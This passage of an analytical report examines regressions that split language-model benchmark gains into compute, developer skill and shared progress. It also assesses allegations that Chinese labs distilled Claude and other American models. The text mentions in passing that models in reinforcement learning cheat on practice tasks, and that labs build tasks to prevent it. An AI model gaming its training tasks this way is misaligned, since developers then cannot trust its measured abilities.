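where *y* is the score after a correction for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. On this scale, a step from 85% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 60%, as it should when scores cannot pass 100%.

The period effect is the average gain across the whole field since the first of three periods. The first period ran from October 2022 to September 2023, the second ended in June 2024, and the third ended in March 2025. Ten major developers each have their own effect, the extra performance their models get beyond what compute and release date predict. The model effect is what remains for each model.

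The estimate for β is 0.789, so ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. Any other effect can then be expressed as the increase in compute that would have the same result:

M = 10^(effect / β)

The effect of shared progress between the first and last periods is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last.

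The same conversion gives a compute factor for each developer:

| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13.4 |
| 01-AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 22.8 |
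| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | about 61 |

These factors compare each developer with a group of small developers, not with the leader. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 means it gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer. Subtracting DeepSeek's effect from OpenAI's gives OpenAI a 4.6-fold advantage over DeepSeek.

That advantage is very uncertain. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are all smaller than about two standard errors, so they are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even if β is exactly right, OpenAI's 95% interval runs from a factor of about 0.2 to about 550. The closed labs also train far larger models than the small developers do, which magnifies any error in β. For a developer with a thousand times the compute of the baseline group, a change of one standard error in β (0.192) shifts the developer effect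 by almost 0.6.

The results also change with the sample. When Mertens and colleagues look only at the major developers' larger models, Nvidia falls from first place to last. DeepSeek leads Nvidia by 2.434 log-odds, and because β in this sample is only 0.467, that lead converts to a compute advantage of more than 100,000-fold. No real difference in skill is that large, so the number more likely comes from one or two unusual Nvidia models in a sample of 61.

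### How much compute explains

A Shapley decomposition attributes 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models to compute, 14% to the developer and about 7% to the release period. The remaining 47% is unexplained variation between models. The developer share is as high as 34% when Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers into larger and smaller ones.

These percentages describe variation in performance across a sample of models, not shares of one lab's lag. Compute's share depends on how much compute varies in the sample, and here the models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If every model had used the same amount, compute's share would be zero, although extra compute would help just as much.

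The paper's best-known result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the top models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each score among the terms of the equation. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The score rose by 2.5 log-odds between the two models. Compute contributed +2.9, more than the entire rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3.

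Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. A Google model at the start of the period needed 10^23.1 operations to score about 15%. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later needed 10^21.4, 50 times fewer. Shared progress and the developer effect contributed about equally to that reduction.

### One leader and one rival

The frontier result shows how the best score rose over two years, but not why one lab trails another on a given date. The coefficients that Mertens and colleagues published can also be applied to a leader and a rival from the same period. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.2%, a gap of 0.70 log-odds.

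| Part of the gap between GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute (63-fold difference) | +1.42 |
| Developer effect | +0.52 |
| Model effect | −1.24 |
| Total | +0.70 |

The difference in compute alone predicts a gap twice as large as the real one, and OpenAI's higher developer effect would widen it further. The model effects cancel most of this predicted gap, because V3 scored well above what the regression predicts for a DeepSeek model of its size, and GPT-4.5 scored below what it predicts for OpenAI. In terms of compute, the model effects favour V3 about 37-fold, while the developer effects favour OpenAI 4.6-fold. Treating the developer effects as skill would therefore make OpenAI appear the more skilled lab, even though a comparison of these two models would favour DeepSeek.

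Both compute figures are also doubtful. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so Mertens and colleagues used a guess from the website LifeArchitect.ai, as they did for other closed models. Their figure is 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10²⁷) operations. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵, about one-sixtieth of that.

They put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 operations. That matches a calculation using all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but V3 uses only 37 billion for each token. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, is 4 × 10²⁴, about 16 times lower. This error makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is and may be one reason it ranks last in the table.

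Replacing only the GPT-4.5 figure with Epoch AI's gives the two models equal compute, so compute explains none of the gap. Replacing both figures gives a 16-fold compute difference, which predicts a gap of 0.95 log-odds, still more than the actual 0.70. DeepSeek would then be about twice as efficient as OpenAI overall, close to the 2.3-fold advantage in the earlier worked example, although rerunning the whole regression with corrected figures would change β.

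Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. V3 then becomes the top model of the last period, and they still find that compute was the main source of progress, contributing 1.5 log-odds. The scores of Llama 2 70B and V3 imply a total rise of 1.8 (the paper's table gives 2.5, the total for GPT-4.5, apparently by mistake). But this check uses the high compute figure for V3. With Epoch AI's R1 estimate instead, V3 had only about five times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and at the same β, compute would explain about 0.55 of the 1.8, or 30%. The claim that compute dominates at the frontier therefore depends heavily on figures that are either guesses or too high.

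### What a developer effect contains

Even a precise estimate of the developer effect would measure more than tacit skill. Mertens and colleagues define the effect to include fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence. A lab can buy datasets and query teacher models, so only part of this list is know-how in people's heads.

The two developers with the highest factors, Microsoft and Nvidia, are also the two for which the compute count leaves out a large part of the work. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text written by stronger models. Phi's total excludes the compute of those stronger models, so the regression counts their contribution as Microsoft's efficiency. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting parts out of a larger model of its own and training what was left to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 operations counted for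 Minitron exclude the larger model's training.

A regression like this one can greatly overstate the efficiency of a distilled model, because it omits the compute used to train the teacher model that the distilled model depends on. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT would look about 30 times as efficient as its teacher in such a regression.

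Some of the developer effect comes from choices that developers have written down. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open models that had only been pretrained and recorded each one's network design and training data mix. They also had each model write thousands of texts from an empty prompt and sorted these by type, such as code, web pages or reference works, because many developers don't describe their data fully. They then tried to predict each model's test scores, first from size and amount of data alone and then with the extra information.

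The extra information reduced the prediction error by 3–28%, depending on the test. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the average error fell from 4.8 percentage points to 4.1. Details about the data, such as the share of computer code, helped most, while design choices unrelated to size mattered little. Liu and colleagues confirmed most of their findings about data by training small models on different mixes. The remaining 4.1 points of error could come from tacit skill, finer differences in data quality, or chance.

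Liu and colleagues also noticed that the Phi models use more question words than other models when they write freely, which suggests that Microsoft trained them on questions and answers. Models that write this way did better on two of the question tests. MMLU-Pro also consists of questions, so part of Microsoft's factor of 60.5 may come from training data that suits the test.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment by Patel and Han in which The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, program code, patents and legal opinions, gave worse results than an older dataset of web pages. They think this is because their test mostly covered ordinary English prose. A lab that trained on The Pile would have looked unskilled on this test but might have looked skilled on a test of legal or scientific knowledge.

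The comparison group causes another problem. The leaderboard's 770 entries derive from 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues assigned each modified model its base model's training data. A "small developer" may therefore be someone who modified Meta's model, so Microsoft's factor partly reflects the difference between training models from scratch and altering other companies' models.

The regression also leaves out experiment compute, so some of what looks like skill at OpenAI or Google may come from having more chips for research.

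The developer effect is a single fixed number for the whole period, so if a lab improved between 2023 and 2025, the improvement shows up in the effects of its later models. Mertens and colleagues list such changes among the possible sources of model effects, along with experimentation and specialisation. Among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile of these effects are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after the regression has removed the differences between companies. On a mathematics test, the spread is 186-fold. If one company's models differ this much, a few releases are weak evidence of how skilled the company is.

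### From a compute factor to months

Converting a compute factor into a time lag requires choosing a rate of progress, so OpenAI's 4.6-fold advantage over DeepSeek in the full sample could correspond to several different lags.

| Assumed rate | Months that a 4.6-fold advantage is worth |
|---|---|
| Shared progress from the first period to the last (7.5-fold in 19.5 months) | 14.7 |
| Shared progress from the first period to the second (7.8-fold in 10.5 months) | 7.8 |
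| Shared progress from the second period to the last | no answer |
| Leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year | 7.4 |
| Leader's effective compute grows 50-fold a year | 4.7 |

The first three rows show how long the field as a whole would take to gain 4.6-fold from better methods, counting from the middle of one period to the middle of the next. The period effects are 0.702 for the second period and 0.692 for the third, so all the measured progress happened between the first two periods. At the later rate, DeepSeek would never catch up through shared progress. Research probably did not stop, though. The period effect is an average over all the models, most of which came from small developers, so it can stay flat while the leaders advance.

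The last two rows use the formula for a backward-looking lag. They give shorter times because the leader's effective compute grows through both better methods and more chips.

The 4.6-fold estimate of OpenAI's advantage over DeepSeek is no more certain than the growth rates. Among the 122 models from major developers, the advantage is 1.9-fold, which at 12-fold annual growth equals a lead of 3.1 months instead of 7.4. Mertens and colleagues found that their developer factors change little if they divide time into quarters or use a smooth trend. This suggests that the factors don't depend much on how release dates are treated, but it doesn't settle which sample or growth rate to use.

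### Skill that looks like compute

Developer effects can understate skill as well as overstate it, because the regression may attribute some skill to compute. As Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, a lab usually tries a method in small experiments before it decides how large a run to pay for. If good methods lead to large runs, then large models do well partly because of their methods, but a regression without data on those methods attributes the whole gain to compute.

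The regression can also be biased the other way and underestimate the effect of compute. A lab with better methods may be able to win with a smaller run, so it has less reason to spend more. Better methods are then correlated with lower compute.

Whitfill worked this out for an earlier study of algorithmic progress, which related a model's error *L* to the amount of training data *D* and the year. With unobserved quality ε included, a simplified version of the true relationship is

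ln *L* = constant − β ln *D* − β_year × year − β ε

Leaving out ε biases the estimate of β whenever ε and *D* are correlated, which also biases the estimated rate of progress, β_year / β. In a simulation where the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between quality and data led to an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 led to 93%. Whitfill warns that the exact numbers depend on how much quality is assumed to vary. The real bias may be large, since experiments that hold the method fixed put β at about 0.37 and the earlier study found about 0.04. The two estimates could also differ for other reasons.

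The developer effects in the newer regression remove part of this bias. If OpenAI is always better than DeepSeek by the same amount, the developer effect absorbs the difference. But it doesn't correct for a lab using its best recipe in its largest run, as a sensible lab would. This makes β too high, so the developers with the most compute look less skilled than they are. If one developer uses ten times as much compute as another, each 0.1 by which β is too high reduces the larger developer's apparent lead by 0.1 log-odds, or a factor of about 1.3.

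The estimates of β vary much more than that. β is 0.467 among the major developers' larger models and 1.096 among their smaller ones. A developer effect of 0.5 log-odds would therefore be equivalent to 12 times as much compute for the larger models and 2.9 times as much for the smaller ones.

### Methods that work better at scale

The regression assumes that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. The LSTM and Transformer experiments of Gundlach and colleagues do not fit this assumption. In the latest version of their paper, they estimate that better methods made training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured at 2023 levels of compute. Two changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as training runs grow.

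Switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Correcting how labs divide their compute between a larger network and more training data gave another 3.7-fold gain. In 2020, researchers had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the network, but a 2022 paper showed that the network and the data should grow together. By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues removed several smaller improvements to the Transformer all at once, its performance got worse by about the same factor at every size they tried.

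Both big changes came from published papers, so they are codified knowledge, but a lab with more chips gains more from them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from better methods is only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² operations. A regression may attribute that difference to compute or to the developer, depending on which other models are in the sample.

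Scale also affects how well a lab can choose its methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. A lab that can only run small experiments may therefore reject it.

This evidence is limited because Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from tiny models across several orders of magnitude. Raising or lowering the measured difference in slope by 25% changes the total gain, though the two big changes still account for most of it. The switch from LSTMs also ended long before 2022, so it cannot have distorted a regression on models from 2022 to 2025.

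Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute became more valuable over time, as it would if newer methods worked better at scale. Their estimate of β rises from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the rise of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.19. The data are therefore consistent with both no change and a rise of 0.5, which would be very large.

### Model families with the same recipe

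One way to separate compute from method is to compare models that differ only in size. Developers often train several sizes of a model with the same methods and data. Within such a family, the staff and their skill are the same too, so a larger model's higher score shows what compute does by itself. Ho and colleagues used this approach to estimate algorithmic progress. They assume that

C = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

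where C is a model's capability on the scale they built from many benchmarks, *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* within each of three families from Meta, then used it to calculate *b* for every other model. They left out distilled models, whose compute doesn't include the teacher's.

The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year (exp(0.297 / 0.168)). Mertens and colleagues' figure of 7.5-fold in 19.5 months equals 3.5-fold a year. But results differed widely among the three families. The estimate is four- to fivefold a year from Llama and Llama 2, and 20-fold from Llama 3.1. Including the uncertainty in each estimate widens the range to between one- and 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result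 but found no good reason to exclude it.

This uncertainty is enough to change which lab looks more skilled. Suppose again that a rival has a tenth of the leader's training compute and is seven months behind. Ho and colleagues found that the leading score on their scale rose by 0.55 units a year, so a seven-month lag is a gap of 0.32 units. The tenfold difference in compute accounts for *k* × ln 10 units of that gap.

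| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Months due to the compute gap | Months left over | More efficient lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 9.0 | −2.0 | Rival, 1.7-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 10.0 | −3.0 | Rival, 2.0-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 6.0 | +1.0 | Leader, 1.4-fold |

With either of the older families, the rival uses its compute better than the leader does, but with Llama 3.1 it uses it less well, and a month of the lag could be due to missing skill. Each family has only four models, and all of them come from one company.

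The method solves Whitfill's problem within a model family, because Meta used one recipe for all the sizes. But it adds the assumption that a tenfold increase in compute helps OpenAI or DeepSeek exactly as much as it helped Meta. If some labs know better than others how to keep a very large run working, *k* differs between labs, and that difference reflects a kind of skill. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could change *k* and say they had too little data to test this.

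### Reasoning models

These regressions omit the biggest change in training methods since 2022, the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1, in September 2024. Mertens and colleagues excluded all ten reasoning models in their data because they could not measure the compute these models use when answering. When they included the ten, the Shapley shares stayed the same. Progress at the frontier depended less on compute, but compute was still the largest factor.

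Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more compute older models would have needed to match reasoning models. Ho and Berg fitted a curve of test scores against compute for OpenAI's older models, then used it to estimate the compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They assume OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute. Other tests and pairs of models gave results between one and 100 times, with a central estimate of about ten. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of the gain came from the reasoning training and half from longer thinking.

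In the MMLU-Pro regression, a tenfold gain equals 0.79 log-odds, more than OpenAI's entire lead over DeepSeek in developer effects. During the few months when only OpenAI had the method, this gain would have made OpenAI look far more skilled than its rivals. Some of that apparent advantage would have been real know-how, but some would have come from an idea OpenAI had not published.

MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold progress a year covers reasoning models and other post-training. It measures how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level of capability has fallen. The lower figure is the median across levels, and the higher one is an average weighted by the analyst's judgement. The analyst accepts that newer models may be better tuned to the tests and that thinking time may be replacing training compute, both of which would make progress look faster than it was.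 The estimate also combines all developers, so it gives the speed of catching up but doesn't show which labs are better at it.

Decomposing performance by developer would require several reasoning models from each lab, with known compute. Epoch AI tried to extend its estimate to Qwen, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok but found too few data points to fit a curve. For DeepSeek, comparing V3 with R1 would also understate the gain from reasoning training, because V3 already had some of the benefit. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, which it had built from an older model, and then built the final R1 from V3.

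## Experiments and estimates on training with a rival's outputs

A lab that trains on a rival's outputs benefits from the rival's training skill, so it can score well on tests even if it lacks that skill itself. When a lab trains on outputs from its own earlier model, as DeepSeek did with V3, it is still relying on its own skill.

Suppose the leader's researchers spend six months learning how to train a model to repair software. They build practice tasks, find out where the model cheats and discard data that makes it worse. Customers see only the finished model's repairs. A rival that collects enough of these repairs and trains on them may gain much of the same ability in weeks, without learning how to build the tasks or spot the cheating. The two models score about the same, but the rival could not have produced the leader's model and may have to wait for the leader's next model before its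 own improves much further.

Distillation can make up for shortages of compute and data as well as skill. Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build open models, calls it a shortcut to more compute in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, because the leader's chips generate the training text. Interconnected, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology, treats it mainly as a quick fix for a lack of data. American labs buy expert-written data from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and Interconnected reports finding no comparable industry on a 2026 visit to the leading Chinese labs. A rival that distils because it cannot buy good data may be just as skilled as the leader, so even an exact measure of what distillation adds would not show how much of it made up for missing skill.

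Distilling well also takes skill. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse, because different sets of training data interact in ways that are hard to predict. A lab that gains a lot from a rival's outputs may therefore be unusually good at using them.

### Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models

The most informative controlled results come from DeepSeek. In January 2025, it released its reasoning model R1 along with several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that it had trained further on R1's outputs. Epoch AI lists the Qwen models' scores on AIME (a hard mathematics contest), MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

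| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

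Training compute per token depends on the number of active parameters, so the largest student uses almost as much per token as R1. The 14B model uses 38% as much and reaches between 83% and 97% of R1's scores. The 7B model uses about a fifth as much and reaches 95% of R1's score on MATH, but only about 70% on the other two tests. The smallest model still does well on MATH, but its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

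Epoch AI also estimates that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than they would otherwise have needed for the same GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less for the same MATH score. Epoch AI finds such a large difference suspicious and warns against relying on any one benchmark.

One likely reason for the difference is that a student model can learn methods from written solutions more easily than it can learn facts. A worked answer to a competition problem shows every step, and the student can learn to imitate the steps. A science question often depends on a fact that the answer to a different question won't contain, and models learn most of their facts in pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes only about four billion tokens of text, which is too little to cover much general knowledge. OpenAI's small "mini" models fit this explanation,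 since they often do worse on tests that require a lot of recall.

Converting scores to compute also exaggerates differences between tests, as it did between groups of models in the MMLU-Pro regression. If a test's score rises only slowly with extra compute, any improvement from another source converts to a very large amount of compute.

The baseline matters most for explaining a lag. The ordinary Qwen2.5 models were not reasoning models, so DeepSeek's distillation trained them to work through problems at length, which helps a great deal in mathematics. A capable lab could have trained the same habit with its own reinforcement learning, but the estimate compares distillation with no reasoning training at all.

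DeepSeek could also train its student models on R1's full written reasoning, which a closed lab's rivals usually cannot do with that lab's models. Lambert notes that OpenAI and Google hide their models' reasoning from customers. Customers also cannot see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which the original form of distillation requires. A rival has only the finished text to imitate, so it should expect a smaller gain than DeepSeek got from its own model.

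### Estimates across many skills

Epoch AI therefore also looked for cases that cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the American institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which at equal size means a sixth of the training compute. Ai2 used distillation as one part of a longer process, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

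The bound is not strict. If the developers of the competing models also trained on a teacher's outputs, the comparison shows only the value of distilling better. The token count also leaves out the compute used to make the data. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says the team used millions of GPU hours for synthetic data, many of them on a government supercomputer. A rival that buys outputs from a closed lab spends money instead of using its own chips for this work, which makes the method attractive to a lab short of chips.

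OpenAI's mini models give a second rough estimate. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Human voters still preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI, unlike a rival, has full access to its own models, and voters comparing everyday answers may not notice missing knowledge.

Based on this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guessed in April 2026 that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, and notes that one case concerns data and the other concerns parameters. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

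A "several-fold" saving could equal a wide range of months. If the leader's effective compute grows 12- to 50-fold a year, a threefold saving equals 3.4 to 5.3 months of lag, and a sixfold saving equals 5.5 to 8.7. For a rival seven months behind, losing its teacher model might lengthen the lag by about half, or might more than double it. These figures assume that a result from small models also holds for a very large model near the frontier.

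### What the number of exchanges shows

Most of the public numbers on how much Chinese labs have used American models come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude to train their own models in breach of its terms, and said it had identified each lab with high confidence. In June it also accused Alibaba, in a letter to two US senators reported by Reuters (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

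| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June 2026) | Agent tasks, software engineering, long tasks |

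The targets for Alibaba come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a study of the accusations by SCSP, a think tank. SCSP describes the counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. The counts are also lower bounds and cover different periods.

An exchange can be a single line or a long piece of work, so Lambert converted the counts into tokens. If each exchange averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150–400 billion. Lambert thinks that is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully; the example answers used to train Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens. Epoch AI suggests a lower figure of perhaps 100 billion for MiniMax, which is still 25 times the amount needed to distil R1.

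Token counts are a poor guide to the effect on a model. On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges contained 1.5–3.8 billion tokens, almost as many as it took to distil R1 into Qwen, but he expects them to have made a negligible difference to DeepSeek's own next model. This is probably because DeepSeek's models had already learned to reason at length, while Qwen2.5 had not, and the same text improves a model much more when it lacks that skill.

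The counts also don't match the quality of the labs' models. In *Kimi K3* (Interconnects, July 2026), Lambert ranked developers by their best model and put Moonshot third, Z.ai fifth and Alibaba eighth. Anthropic had attributed more than eight times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, and had not named Z.ai in either disclosure. The comparison is rough because Moonshot's count stops in February and omits any later use of Claude for K3.

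MiniMax's behaviour is better evidence of how valuable the data is. Anthropic detected its campaign while it was still running, and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax evidently thought the newer teacher was better, but the switch doesn't show how much better, since outputs are cheap compared with a cluster of chips. As Mowshowitz remarks in *On Kimi K3*, Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little.

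It is also unclear from the counts how labs used the text. Lambert thinks they use most of it to clean and rewrite data they already have. Some of it may never have gone into a released model. But the counts cover only Claude, and NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that six Chinese firms also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok.

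### The replies, and the timing of Kimi K3

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. China's foreign ministry called the three US agencies' September accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific self-reliance (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). China responded similarly in July, when the White House accused Moonshot over Kimi K3 (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

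In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had secretly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, on a large scale. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who said that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Other AI researchers objected that US officials had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

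*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the interval at 37 days, counting from Fable 5's first launch in June. The discrepancy may be due to the interruption that began when Anthropic disabled the model worldwide, after the US government restricted it on 12 June. Either interval is too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but long enough to add a teacher's answers during post-training. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models long before Fable 5 launched. Xian's reply is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable 5, but not against the narrower claim that Fable 5 improved K3.

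### Looking for the teacher in the student's answers

Another approach is to look for traces of the rival's model in the trained model's answers. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 identifies itself as Claude 15% of the time. A model trained on Claude's answers can easily learn to call itself Claude.

A model can also pick up the name Claude from the web, where people post large amounts of AI-written text. Microsoft set out to develop a reasoning model without any teacher, but the researcher Beren Millidge doubts that it could have removed every trace of other models' reasoning from its training data, since so much of that reasoning is now online. A lab could also delete a teacher's name from its data, so a model that never calls itself Claude might still have learned from Claude. The 15% is the share of answers to one kind of question,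 and a small amount of badly filtered data could produce it without adding anything to the model's ability.

For a more convincing test, researchers could train a program to recognise the writing of each Claude version, then check whether K3's answers resemble Fable 5's more than those of older versions, whose text has had years to spread across the web. A closer match to Fable 5 would suggest that K3's developers had recently trained it directly on Fable 5's outputs. But a similar style would not show how many points of K3's score came from those outputs.

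### How much work distillation leaves undone

US officials and Anthropic think Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation. Kratsios said in April that it lets foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The agencies went further in September, when they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy and claimed that it makes development significantly faster. Just Security, a site on law and national security, argues that China's gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone, and cites disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

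The accusers have mostly documented that these labs used rivals' outputs. To show that the labs depended on those outputs, they would need to know how far the labs would have got without them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer because it competes with these firms, and in its February post it uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips.

Lambert and Millidge think the effect is much smaller. Both have an interest in the question because they have worked on models trained with other models' outputs, but their argument rests on how labs train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training adjusts the model's own choices, so a rival's outputs can't replace the model's own attempts. Lambert says that generating these attempts takes up most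 of the computing in this stage.

According to Millidge, labs mainly use a teacher's outputs earlier, to get the model to the point where some of its attempts succeed. A simple calculation shows what that is worth. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a model's probability of success on each attempt, *p*, is 0.001, the lab needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If training on a teacher model's examples raises *p* to 0.1, it needs seven. The lab therefore needs about a hundredth as many attempts to get its first successes, but this saving shrinks as the model improves. A lab without a teacher can still have its model make many attempts and train it on the successful ones, which takes more computing but requires no secret technique.

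Millidge thinks the harder problems are making varied tasks that the model can't cheat, checking answers reliably, and keeping training stable when attempts arrive late from thousands of chips. A lab has to build these capabilities itself, and they are good examples of where tacit skill might matter. If Millidge is right, distillation does little to hide a lab's lack of skill in reinforcement learning, because the lab would fail at that later stage however many outputs it had bought.

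As evidence, Millidge points to a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning from a teacher model. The method was less efficient and the model somewhat odd, but it learned to reason. This shows that a capable lab can do without a teacher at that stage. The test is not perfectly clean, because the base model was trained on web text that may have included other models' answers, and the US agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models for both V3 and R1.

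The argument about reinforcement learning also leaves out part of what a teacher model can do. Anthropic says that labs use Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks as well as answers, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers as a reward system would. A model that writes tasks and grades answers helps with the problems that Millidge calls hard. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude for grading during a live training run, given how the requests were spread out, but a lab can prepare tasks in advance.

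Interconnected reaches a conclusion similar to Millidge's through a different argument. It argues that distillation is mostly done by independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, because a lab inside a large company can use that company's data. It expects that losing access would set labs back only until a Chinese data industry developed. Part of this argument has held up poorly. The newsletter noted that Anthropic had caught none of the big companies' labs, but Anthropic's largest accusation turned out to concern Alibaba. Alibaba may still need rivals' outputs less than Moonshot does, but it evidently found them useful despite having plenty of its own data.

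Kimi K3 strengthened the sceptics' case. Lambert thought its quality showed that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the belief that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but explains nowhere near all of its performance, and that K3 may perform in practice about as well as expected for its size. Osmonbekov reports another explanation from the analyst Brendan Burke, who credits Chinese labs with algorithms that make attention about ten times simpler to compute. Attention is the computationally demanding step in which a model relates each piece of text to the rest.

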